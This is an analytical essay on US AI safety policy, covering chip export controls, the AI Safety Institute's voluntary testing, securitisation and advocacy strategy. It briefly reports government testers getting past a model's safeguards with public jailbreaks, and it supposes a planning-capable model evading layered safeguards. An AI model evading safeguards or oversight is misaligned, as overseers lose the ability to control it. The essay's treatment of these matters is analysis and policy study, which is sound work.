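Engineers can then work backwards from the threshold. Suppose a plant overheats dangerously about once a year, and the public will accept one accident every 10,000 years. The emergency shutdown may fail at most once in every 10,000 times that operators need it. Many industries use a grading scheme that would put a shutdown this reliable at safety integrity level 4, the strictest. At level 1, the loosest, it could fail up to once in ten times. The operator supports its figure with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

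Khlaaf and Myers West complain that no public body has set such thresholds for AI. Nobody has said how many deaths from a model's errors would be acceptable, so the companies decide. Starr considered it a mark of autocracy when technical experts made these decisions instead of advising on them. The contrast with the nuclear age is somewhat overstated, since Starr was himself an expert proposing numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did eventually publish safety goals for power plants, but only in 1983, about 25 years after the first commercial plant opened. The Pentagon also has a general safety standard that defines acceptable risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West want the military to hold AI to it.

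### Safety revisionism

They use the term "safety revisionism" for the practice of giving loose new meanings to words that have strict ones in engineering. Three of their examples are these:

| Term | Meaning in safety engineering or security | Meaning at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The system does not harm people or its surroundings in a given use | The model follows human intentions, and its dangerous abilities do not spread |
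| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a threshold someone has already set | A basis for choosing a target, or an argument that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack, to see whether an organisation detects it and responds | Probing a model for harmful answers |

A military buyer who hears that a model has a safety case may assume the old meaning and believe that the model meets a defence standard, when the company tested something else. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify one aircraft design against the requirements for that design, rather than "vehicles" in general. Tests showing that a model solves puzzles well and refuses to explain how to make a pathogen don't establish that it can translate an intercepted phone call.

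Khlaaf and Myers West's gravest example is Gaza. The Israeli military used foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, even though such models are less accurate in Arabic, and the results could feed into other systems that recommend targets. Another Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile phone signals, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. The Pentagon created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force measured general capabilities instead of following established defence practice, and its work ended in a new unit for rapid experimentation.

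Khlaaf and Myers West think that talk of an arms race and of existential risk made all this easier. In their view, officials who believe AI might determine which country dominates the world will fear delay more than error and accept unreliable systems. Those officials will then take evaluations designed for distant catastrophes as assurance that someone has checked the systems. Khlaaf and Myers West even attribute Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025 to the new vocabulary. In the same speech, Vance called for reliable power plants, whose reliability depends on safety engineering.

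Statements by former officials support the part of the charge about an arms race. Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's special adviser on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, that he was "deathly afraid" of America repeating the British and French mistake with the tank. The British and French invented the tank in the First World War, and the Germans worked out how to use it in the Second. Jake Sullivan, in a mid-2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said the national security memorandum of October 2024 instructed the agencies to adopt AI faster.

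The part about existential risk has less support. Sullivan said that he took extinction seriously but found it "too imponderable at the moment", and preferred to work on cyberattacks, weapons and jobs. Fear of China seems to have been reason enough for the Pentagon to hurry. Khlaaf and Myers West show that the words have changed and that armies use unreliable systems, but not that the change in words led armies to use them. Nor do they show that the Israeli army was acting on anything a safety organisation had said. They also treat companies and safety organisations as almost one group. PauseAI wants to stop the training of the most powerful models, whereas Anthropic supplies the Pentagon; WBUR (2026) described reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in strikes on Iran.

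### Technical standards and political power

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warned against relying on the word "safety" in November 2023, about two weeks after Biden signed the AI order. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) granted that Harris's broad definition was clever politics, because it united people who feared extinction with people who feared biased software. But he thought the second group would lose out. Once everyone agreed that the aim was safe AI, the government could respond with audits, standards and reporting requirements without anyone having to discuss whether employers should be able to watch their workers all day.

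Chen's precedent comes from *The First Civil Right*, a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence." Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the state more respectable. Officials began modernising the police, reformers could only ask whether each arrest had followed the rules, and prisons grew.

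The analogy offers a prediction about AI policy but no evidence that it came true. Chen acknowledged that the order dealt with housing, work and education as well as frontier models. His argument also conflicts with that of Khlaaf and Myers West, who share his distrust of the safety movement but want stricter technical standards, with the public choosing the limits. A limit on deaths would constrain an army, but it would do nothing for a warehouse worker who objects to constant monitoring by software that works perfectly. Chen is right that safety is the wrong category for such complaints.

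### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped treating advanced chips as ordinary exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the main changes:

- Sellers needed a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, or computers containing them. The rule also covered some chips made outside the US.
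- They needed a licence for anything intended for a Chinese supercomputer.
- They needed a licence to supply factories in China that made advanced chips, such as processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. If the factory was Chinese-owned, officials would presume that the answer was no.
- Americans could not help such factories develop or make chips without a licence.

Officials gave military reasons for the controls, saying that China used these chips to design weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. Three weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022) had explained the thinking behind the rules in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the US used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but would now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Commerce officials repeated that phrase when they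 briefed the public on the controls, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted.

Jacob Davis attributed this to the safety movement. In *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in Jacobin in February 2024, he wrote that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. White House officials who had belonged to the think tank had already written about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. The clearest case is Saif Khan, who published repeatedly on chip controls at CSET, recommended them to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council staff the next month. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, urged Congress in 2020 to control the equipment that makes advanced chips, and then worked on technology and national security in the White House.

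CSET's advice was more cautious than the policy. In February 2020 its *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, by Carrick Flynn, favoured controls on chip-making equipment but called the chips "not yet a promising target." Flynn expected that if America restricted chips first, China would learn to make its own. Later that year CSET advised the next administration to control the equipment together with allies, and to restrict AI chips only for certain uses. The October 2022 rules covered both chips and equipment, and the US acted before it had brought in the Dutch and the Japanese. CSET plainly influenced the direction of the policy, but "carefully directed" overstates its role.

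Some effective altruists accept much of this. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to an earlier article by Davis, Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), agreed that CSET had been a major contributor and found the rise in tension "fairly concerning." But the commenter rejected Davis's claim that the controls had devastated supply chains, arguing that China made only about a tenth of the world's chips and that the rules did not stop other countries from making them.

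Buchanan's account suggests that the influence ran from the advisers to the state. He named five people, including himself and Khan, who arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. They based this partly on a 2020 paper by Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic, which found that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. Sullivan, though busy with Afghanistan and Ukraine, heard them out. Khan and Buchanan had both published their case before they took office, whereas co-optation would mean that their aims had changed once they were there.

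Buchanan argues that the chip controls make sense even to someone who never expects AI to match human intelligence, because the same chips help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. He calls everything in that public justification "completely true", although his own conviction plainly went further. He also says the controls only buy time, and that a country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time.

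Sullivan defends the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest. He says the US can't supply chips to Chinese civilians alone, because China's technology companies have deep ties to its military under a doctrine of civil-military fusion. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, objected that the yard kept growing, as the stated aim moved from denying China certain weapons to denying it frontier models, and then to having ten times as many AI workers. Sullivan replied that nobody wanted to deprive Chinese patients of AI doctors, but conceded that large language models had changed officials' view of what belonged inside the fence.

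Labenz also compared the controls with the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. Sullivan answered that people who make this comparison usually also say the controls don't work, and that the two claims contradict each other. But both can be true, because a policy may fail to stop China building advanced AI and still convince its leaders that America means to keep their country weak. Sullivan makes a stronger argument when he says he has seen no sign of China deciding to fight over chips, and that his administration opened talks with Beijing on AI risk while the controls were in force.

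### From safety to security

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name later that year. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns things that might fail by themselves, like an aircraft, from security, which concerns attacks. The British institute would now concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave out bias and free speech.

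The Center thought the new focus neglected AI systems, such as those running an electricity grid, that malfunction without anyone intending harm. It compared this to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the condition of the aeroplane. But it did not want to fight over the name, and was willing to see America adopt it as long as the US institute kept working on both kinds of risk.

Three weeks later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) went much further in the same direction, arguing in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should look at AI "through a national security lens." Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with a Pentagon contract. They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured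 destruction.

MAIM rests on two reasons a country has to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. The rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the system. Either way, the threatened country would do better to wreck the project than to wait. It could start by spying, then secretly sabotage the training, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Since large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, each side should expect sabotage and hold back from trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. They recommend that governments agree on what would provoke which response, and build data centres far from cities.

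They also want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and to adopt AI-enabled weapons. But they reject a government crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would notice it and might attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising, since it would slow both sides down, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, the threat of missile strikes would be the only deterrent left.

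A week after the strategy appeared, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht objected to its premise in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He saw little sign that the security agencies were taking over. The Pentagon's AI contracts were tiny compared with its budget, and Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres, almost entirely in civilian terms. Yet people in AI policy were discussing how the agencies should take over and had stopped asking whether they should.

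Leicht thinks such predictions can make themselves come true, because the people who make them often stand to gain:

- AI companies could build relationships with government that no newcomer could match.
- Defence contractors could win contracts that last for decades.
- Safety advocates could appeal to Republicans, who won't regulate a commercial product but might agree to make a strategic one safer.

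Other groups then rewrite their own proposals to fit the predicted future, funding follows, and the prediction starts to look like a consensus. Leicht expects the public to lose most. Officials could dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret evidence and declare the balance of risks and benefits a security matter that voters need not discuss. He also expects military competition to make developers cut corners.

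His theory is hard to test, because a self-fulfilling prophecy that has come true looks the same as a correct prediction. The military's use of Claude a year later fits Leicht's fears, but it also fits the simpler explanation that armies adopt useful tools. There is some evidence that persuasion matters. Sullivan said that demonstrations of AI systems "definitely made an impression" on him early in his time as national security adviser, though he did not say who gave them.

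Leicht's claim that securitisation can't be undone looks too strong. Chips were the most securitised part of AI policy, yet in 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's limits, and then relented. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying of the president by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Security arguments also don't reliably produce safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how companies told the government that national security required fewer rules, so that America could stay ahead. Advocates who adopt security language to win over Republicans may be helping those companies argue against regulation.

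### Threats that only a government can deal with

The best reply to all these critics is that some of the dangers are national security matters, whatever anyone calls them. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult, with limited expertise, made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group could make a pathogen with guidance from AI, and note that some models without safeguards already beat experts on virology tests. They point out that power and water companies may run software with known flaws for years because they cannot shut down to fix it. Sullivan had to deal with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had planted malicious software in American infrastructure.

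A nonprofit can't intercept a terrorist's messages, stop a shipment of chips at the border or threaten a foreign government with retaliation. Even testing can require the state, because only people with clearance can tell whether a model has revealed a real nuclear secret. Advocates also saw AI as a security threat without officials having to impose that view on them. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement had already listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Hendrycks still warned in 2025 that a full-speed race to automate AI research would probably end in loss of control. Advocates who feared engineered pathogens and then helped officials guard against them were achieving a goal they already had.

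But the government can address a real security threat without handing it to the security agencies. Both the Biden AI order and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such screening protects against biological weapons through a published civilian rule that outsiders can read and criticise. Leicht's objection to secrecy therefore still holds. So does Khlaaf and Myers West's narrower point about testing, because tests of whether a model will help a terrorist don't show whether it will pick out the right building for a military commander.

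Describing AI as a weapon can also backfire. Anthropic had helped make the case that frontier models need controls like those on nuclear technology. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that the Pentagon turned this case against the company when it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

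## The charge that government ignored safety

Andreessen and the critics of securitisation disagree about who used whom, but both assume that the advocates' warnings led officials to take substantial action. Other critics see little sign of such action. In their view, safety advocates won meetings, federal posts and a polite hearing in the White House, but when Biden left office almost nothing in American law required AI companies to make their models safer.

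### "Everything is voluntary"

Much of the evidence for this charge comes from Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser. The columnist Ezra Klein (2025) interviewed him that March for a New York Times podcast episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Buchanan had called Klein after leaving the White House because he wanted to warn people. He expected that within a few years, probably while Trump was still president, AI systems would come close to doing any mental task a person can do.

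Klein agreed with the forecast but could not reconcile it with the policy. He complained that people kept telling him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, then gave vague answers when he asked what to do about it. He summed up Buchanan's account: "We have done very little to hold this technology back. Everything is voluntary."

The summary was fair. Buchanan had said that the administration "did not put anything close to regulation in place", except for the Biden AI order's rule on sharing safety test results. The rule applied to only a few companies, and Buchanan said some of their chief executives estimated that complying took one day of employee work.

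Buchanan justified this restraint by saying that the most powerful systems would arrive under a later president, so his team was "building a foundation" for its successors. He also argued that officials should understand a problem before acting, and that they could see powerful AI coming "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027. He made an exception only for the chip controls.

The history of open-weight models supports him. Six months after the Commerce Department decided not to restrict them, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model. An American ban would have stopped Meta from publishing its models but would not have affected DeepSeek.

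Buchanan's argument works less well for testing. Even without knowing what the tests would find, officials could have asked Congress to make companies submit their models for testing. Buchanan listed whether to make testing mandatory among the decisions he was leaving to Trump's team. If he was right about the timing, that team would have very little time to build on his work.

The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, makes a harsher version of the charge. It argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI harms people, and that both Biden and Trump made the government the "chief enabler" of American AI companies. One detail in Buchanan's account fits this view. He said the companies mostly told him to get ready, and that their nearest thing to a specific request was for a lot more electricity.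 In his last week or so in office, Biden signed an order to speed up the building of power supplies and data centres. Buchanan had his own reasons for wanting the order, including cleaner power and keeping data centres out of the Middle East, but it met the companies' request when safety advocates were still waiting for a testing law.

Buchanan denied that the companies had captured the policy. He said they had not known that the duty to share test results was coming, and that not all of them were pleased. Klein played him a clip of Andreessen describing the May 2024 meetings. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and remembered concerns about start-ups and competition. He defended the administration's record on competition but neither confirmed nor denied the remarks about two or three companies. Both accounts could be true, because a government that relied on voluntary promises in its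 first term might still have planned something stricter for its second.

### Founding the AI Safety Institute

Buchanan named the AI Safety Institute as an example of his "foundation", and it is the clearest test of that claim. The administration announced the institute at the British summit of November 2023. VentureBeat reported that when Commerce appointed the institute's first leaders in February 2024, officials had disclosed little about how it would work or who would pay for it. Its parent agency, NIST, had about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion, and was already short of money.

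Senators from both parties asked for $10 million for a new institute at NIST. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, four of them explained that NIST would use the money to hire staff, speed up work on testing environments and pay for joint research. Congress agreed to "up to" that amount for the 2024 fiscal year, which Senate Democrats called a strong down payment. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) notes that Congress cut NIST's total budget by more than 10 per cent that year. Based on VentureBeat's figure for the budget, the cut was at least $160 million, or 16 times the most the institute could receive.

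The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, recruited quickly. When she left in February 2025, most of her staff were still in their probationary period, which typically lasts a year for federal employees. She wrote in a farewell post that no other group in the US government could match their technical skill.

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would study the models' abilities and risks and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements, which were memorandums of understanding, as not legally binding. NIST would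 not publish them, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore could not check whether either company had promised to act if a test went badly.

### What the tests could stop

The first published test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American and British institutes measured how well it could do biology research, hack into computers and write software, and then tried to break its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records that the American testers used publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Most of these jailbreaks worked, and the British testers also routinely got past the safeguards.

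The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and the public could read the results four weeks later. The release was not necessarily reckless, since other companies' safeguards had the same weakness and Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most of the biology questions. But even if the testers had found something much more alarming, their formal role would still have been to tell the company and suggest improvements. Officials elsewhere in government could have put pressure on Anthropic informally, but the institute itself had no power to delay a release.

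The second test, of OpenAI's o1, was more thorough in places. The American testers gave the model 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, with ten attempts at each. It solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model they tried. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency reviewed records of the attempts. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release." The testers had limited time with the model, their version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one, and it had trouble using software tools, so they may have underestimated what it could do.

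Buchanan could fairly say that this was a start. Within about a year, the government had set up such an office and begun examining leading models before their public release. Neither test found a model dangerous enough to need blocking, but the tests show that the government had no means of blocking one and depended on the companies for access, time and working versions of the models.

A statute could have made the AI Safety Institute harder to abolish. Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the institute as existing "on a temporary basis" and wanted Congress to help continue its work. The Center for AI Policy made a similar appeal in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. Young, a Republican, sponsored a bill with Democratic support, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, that would have given the institute a legal basis. But the bill's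 original text placed the institute under a heading that began "Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Standards." Even if Congress had passed it, the institute would probably have had no more power over a company that wanted to release a model.

Congress did not pass the bill. Axios (2025) reported that Ted Cruz killed it because he saw it as a way for the Biden administration to over-regulate AI. His spokesperson said that Cruz and the committee's Republicans thought the institute was built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'"

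### The reversal of 2025

Trump rescinded the Biden AI order on his first day in office. The law firm Mintz (2025) called this partly symbolic, since agencies had already completed more than 60 of the studies, guidance documents and advisory councils that Biden had commissioned. Three days after rescinding the order, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his goal of "global AI dominance." Neither the rescission nor the replacement abolished the AI Safety Institute.

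Vice President Vance explained the new approach at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. The American delegation included none of the AI Safety Institute's technical staff, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he told the audience, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

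Vance made four promises, which Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes in full. The administration would keep American AI technology the world's standard and encourage other countries to use it. It would avoid "excessive regulation", which he said could kill the industry just as it was taking off. It would keep AI free of ideological bias and prevent its use for censorship. It would also pursue growth that created jobs, because he believed AI would make workers more productive and never replace them.

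Vance did not reject all precautions. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, quotes him as saying his position did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window." Some coverage also made too much of America's refusal to sign the summit's declaration, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). More than 60 governments signed it, including China's. Britain also refused, but continued to run the best-known government programme for testing frontier models.

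Klein thought the new administration deserved a serious answer because several people at or near the top had thought hard about AI. As he understood them, they would rather break things and fix them than move too slowly out of caution. Buchanan replied that people avoided early American railways because of crashes, and that traffic grew after better signals and air brakes made them safer. Klein offered nuclear power as a counterexample. Most of its accidents killed few people, but they frightened the public so much that, in the view of its supporters, regulation then stifled the industry.

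Neither example settles the argument. The railways became safer after many crashes, which is close to what Klein thought the administration had in mind. The nuclear industry might have faced fewer rules if it had avoided its accidents. For AI, the answer depends on whether the first serious accidents will be small enough to learn from. Safety advocates doubt they will be, so they want tests before release.

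On 19 February, a week after the speech, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs at any moment, which would leave the institute "gutted." *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported an estimate of as many as 500 dismissals across NIST. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, accused the administration of "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe." Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China."

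The actual cuts were much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of whom worked in the offices that subsidise American chip factories. Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff. Axios had earlier reported, in an article on Congress, that everyone at the institute had technical expertise, so its testers seem to have kept their jobs. Young and two other Republican senators had opposed deep cuts to the agency, but nobody has shown that they changed the outcome.

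### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had long used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The institute had never regulated anyone, so the complaint about regulation fits it badly. The censorship complaint has slightly more basis, because Biden officials had asked the institute to work on standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and its testers had checked whether Claude would refuse harmful requests. NIST acknowledged that people often disagree about what is harmful.

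The practical changes were mixed:

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, as announced in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Risks officials named | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI accidents | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Not covered by its published tests | Tests for abilities, backdoors and foreign influence |
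| Work abroad | Helped form a network of safety institutes | Resists foreign rules that burden American companies |

Supporters of the institute disagreed about what had happened. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Which of them was right depends on the danger being considered. Lutnick kept the tests relevant to terrorists using AI to make a weapon, so people who mainly feared that had lost little. Those who feared that people would lose control of AI had lost more, because accidents no longer appeared among the listed risks, although the words "such as" left room for them.

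Testing also continued after the name change. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in effect in May 2026. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted light-touch standards that the rest of the world would follow. A voluntary testing office suited that aim, and it survived partly because it imposed so few demands.

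### Indifference or limited power

There is a good case that Biden's officials produced so few binding rules because they lacked the legal power and could not get more from Congress, rather than because they cared too little about safety. An executive order cannot create new powers, and NIST had no power to regulate. Republicans controlled the House from January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Congress would not give a legal basis even to a voluntary institute with a $10 million budget, so it was unlikely to approve federal permits for frontier models.

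The chip controls also suggest that the administration lacked legal power rather than concern for safety. Congress had already given the Commerce Department strong powers over exports, and the administration used them forcefully. At home, where it had no comparable law, it relied mostly on promises from companies. But officials who cared more about China than about safety would have done the same, so the contrast doesn't settle whether the administration took safety seriously. The failure of Young's bill is ambiguous too. Cruz opposed it, but Democrats controlled the Senate floor in 2024 and might have found time for it if they had considered it urgent.

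Buchanan blamed Congress for the lack of robust action on workers who lose their jobs to AI, saying it would require legislation, which was "not in the cards at all". When Klein challenged him about voluntary safety measures, he spoke of humility instead. This suggests that some officials took the danger seriously but thought it too early for stricter rules. Sullivan's remark that extinction was "too imponderable at the moment" is also more consistent with this reading than with indifference. However, Buchanan was defending his own record, and humility is a more flattering explanation than having had other priorities.

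Lack of power explains much less of the government's inaction after January 2025. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, and could have passed Young's bill or something stronger. Young held it back while he waited to learn what the White House wanted. Trump's officials said openly that they considered heavy regulation a mistake, so we can infer little from their choice about what Biden's officials would have done with the same majorities.

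Records from the Biden White House could distinguish between the explanations. If officials drafted a mandatory testing law and dropped it after counting votes in Congress, that would be good evidence that their power was limited. If their own lawyers found an existing law that allowed mandatory tests and officials declined to use it, opposition in Congress would not explain that decision well. The reasons they gave at the time would then show whether they thought the science was too immature or had no interest. Budget papers would also help, by showing whether the White House asked for far more than $10 million and was refused, or never asked. So would the list of what Biden's staff wanted from Senate leaders in the last weeks of 2024, when Young's bill was still pending.

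## The case for working inside government and the case for staying outside

By the end of the Biden administration, the safety movement had won a testing office without powers and few binding domestic rules. Some of its members think this was because they had too few people in government, while others think they relied on government posts and neglected the public. Both camps want governments to prevent companies from building systems that nobody can control, but they disagree about what makes officials act.

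### Working inside

The argument for working inside government has three premises:

1. Officials will make decisions about AI whether or not they understand it, and most of them lack the technical knowledge.
2. A crisis leaves no time to set up an office, hire its staff and win officials' trust, so somebody has to do it beforehand.
3. If a safety-minded expert turns down a post, someone else takes it, perhaps someone who cares less about the danger.

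Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that "we cannot rely exclusively on companies" to govern important technologies, but that government struggles to do so without independent expertise. When he recruited for CSET, he found it risky to hire technical people who had never worked in policy, and easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. Horizon gives technical people about ten weeks of part-time training and then pays them for a year or two in a government office or think tank. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023. Zwetsloot did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. RAND's Sella Nevo made a similar case when he defended sharing research with policymakers as RAND's ordinary work.

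Neither man was arguing for a particular safety policy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts choose the work, and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of capture, but it makes Horizon an indirect way to pursue safety. A donor who supports it for the sake of safety must expect either that officials who understand AI will start to worry about it or, as critics suspect, that applicants are already worried.

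The AI Safety Institute is the best American example of building an institution early. It was still testing models in 2026, under a different name and president, though it still could not block their release.

An official's impact depends on who would otherwise have had the post. The difference may be large if the runner-up was an industry lobbyist, but it is close to nothing if the runner-up was another Horizon fellow, and in that case the official has also given up whatever she might have said in public. The argument for taking a post to keep out someone worse is therefore weaker than it sounds, and it would also justify taking a job at a company that builds the systems she fears.

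*The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety, describes how insiders gain influence in meetings with officials. Newcomers tend to arrive with a "bazooka", a prepared warning that they deliver regardless of what the official wants to discuss. The co-founder prefers to help with the official's current problem first, so that the official trusts the adviser by the time the warning comes. Perhaps three or four people in the French executive matter on AI, and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can do lasting damage. About 70 per cent of the Center's work is private memos and letters to a single policymaker. The Center used this method to get questions about whistleblowers and risk thresholds into a reporting framework that the G7 had started for AI companies.

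The co-founder concedes that access to the executive "most likely evaporates on election day", which is roughly what happened in Washington in January 2025. A commenter on the essay added that private advice attracts no public criticism, so nobody corrects bad advice, and that an adviser who wants to stay trusted has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. The co-founder measures influence by how often official documents cite the Center's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators about extinction risk, objects that officials cite language they already found acceptable. The count may therefore rise because the government has influenced the Center's advice.

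Some of the disagreement between insiders and outsiders is technical. Insiders often accept small gains because they think of safety as a stack of imperfect layers. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous model in ten. If they fail independently, all three together miss only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if one ability, such as long-term planning, lets a model evade all three, together they still miss one in ten. Anyone who expects the second result will see little point in spending years on another reporting rule. The co-founder thinks legal safeguards such as audits and liability fail for different enough reasons to be worth stacking, but is less sure about technical ones.

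### Staying outside

The outsiders' argument also has three premises:

1. Insiders ask only for what officials might accept, because asking for more could cost them their access.
2. Politicians act when voters press them to, and people who fund AI safety have spent little on bringing that about.
3. When the resulting policy is weak, the movement shares the blame, because its own people helped to write it and vouched for it.

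Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, has made the case for staying outside most persistently. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she says she saw an approach "that wasn't being tried" after a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development. Her group lobbies, educates the public and campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI. In 2023 Elmore argued that the movement was using only half of the available tactics. Its members had learned to work quietly when the public thought AI risk was science fiction, and they kept doing so after polls showed that most Americans were worried. She thought public pressure would also help insiders. For instance, an outside group that tests models would have less reason to fear losing access if the company needed its approval to reassure customers.

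Elmore also thinks insiders confuse people, because most people find it strange that someone would help build a dangerous technology to protect them from it, and so conclude that the insider is insincere or attempting regulatory capture. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives going to the same parties and dating each other. She has since become more critical. According to Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she now accuses respected members of the safety community by name of selling out the cause.

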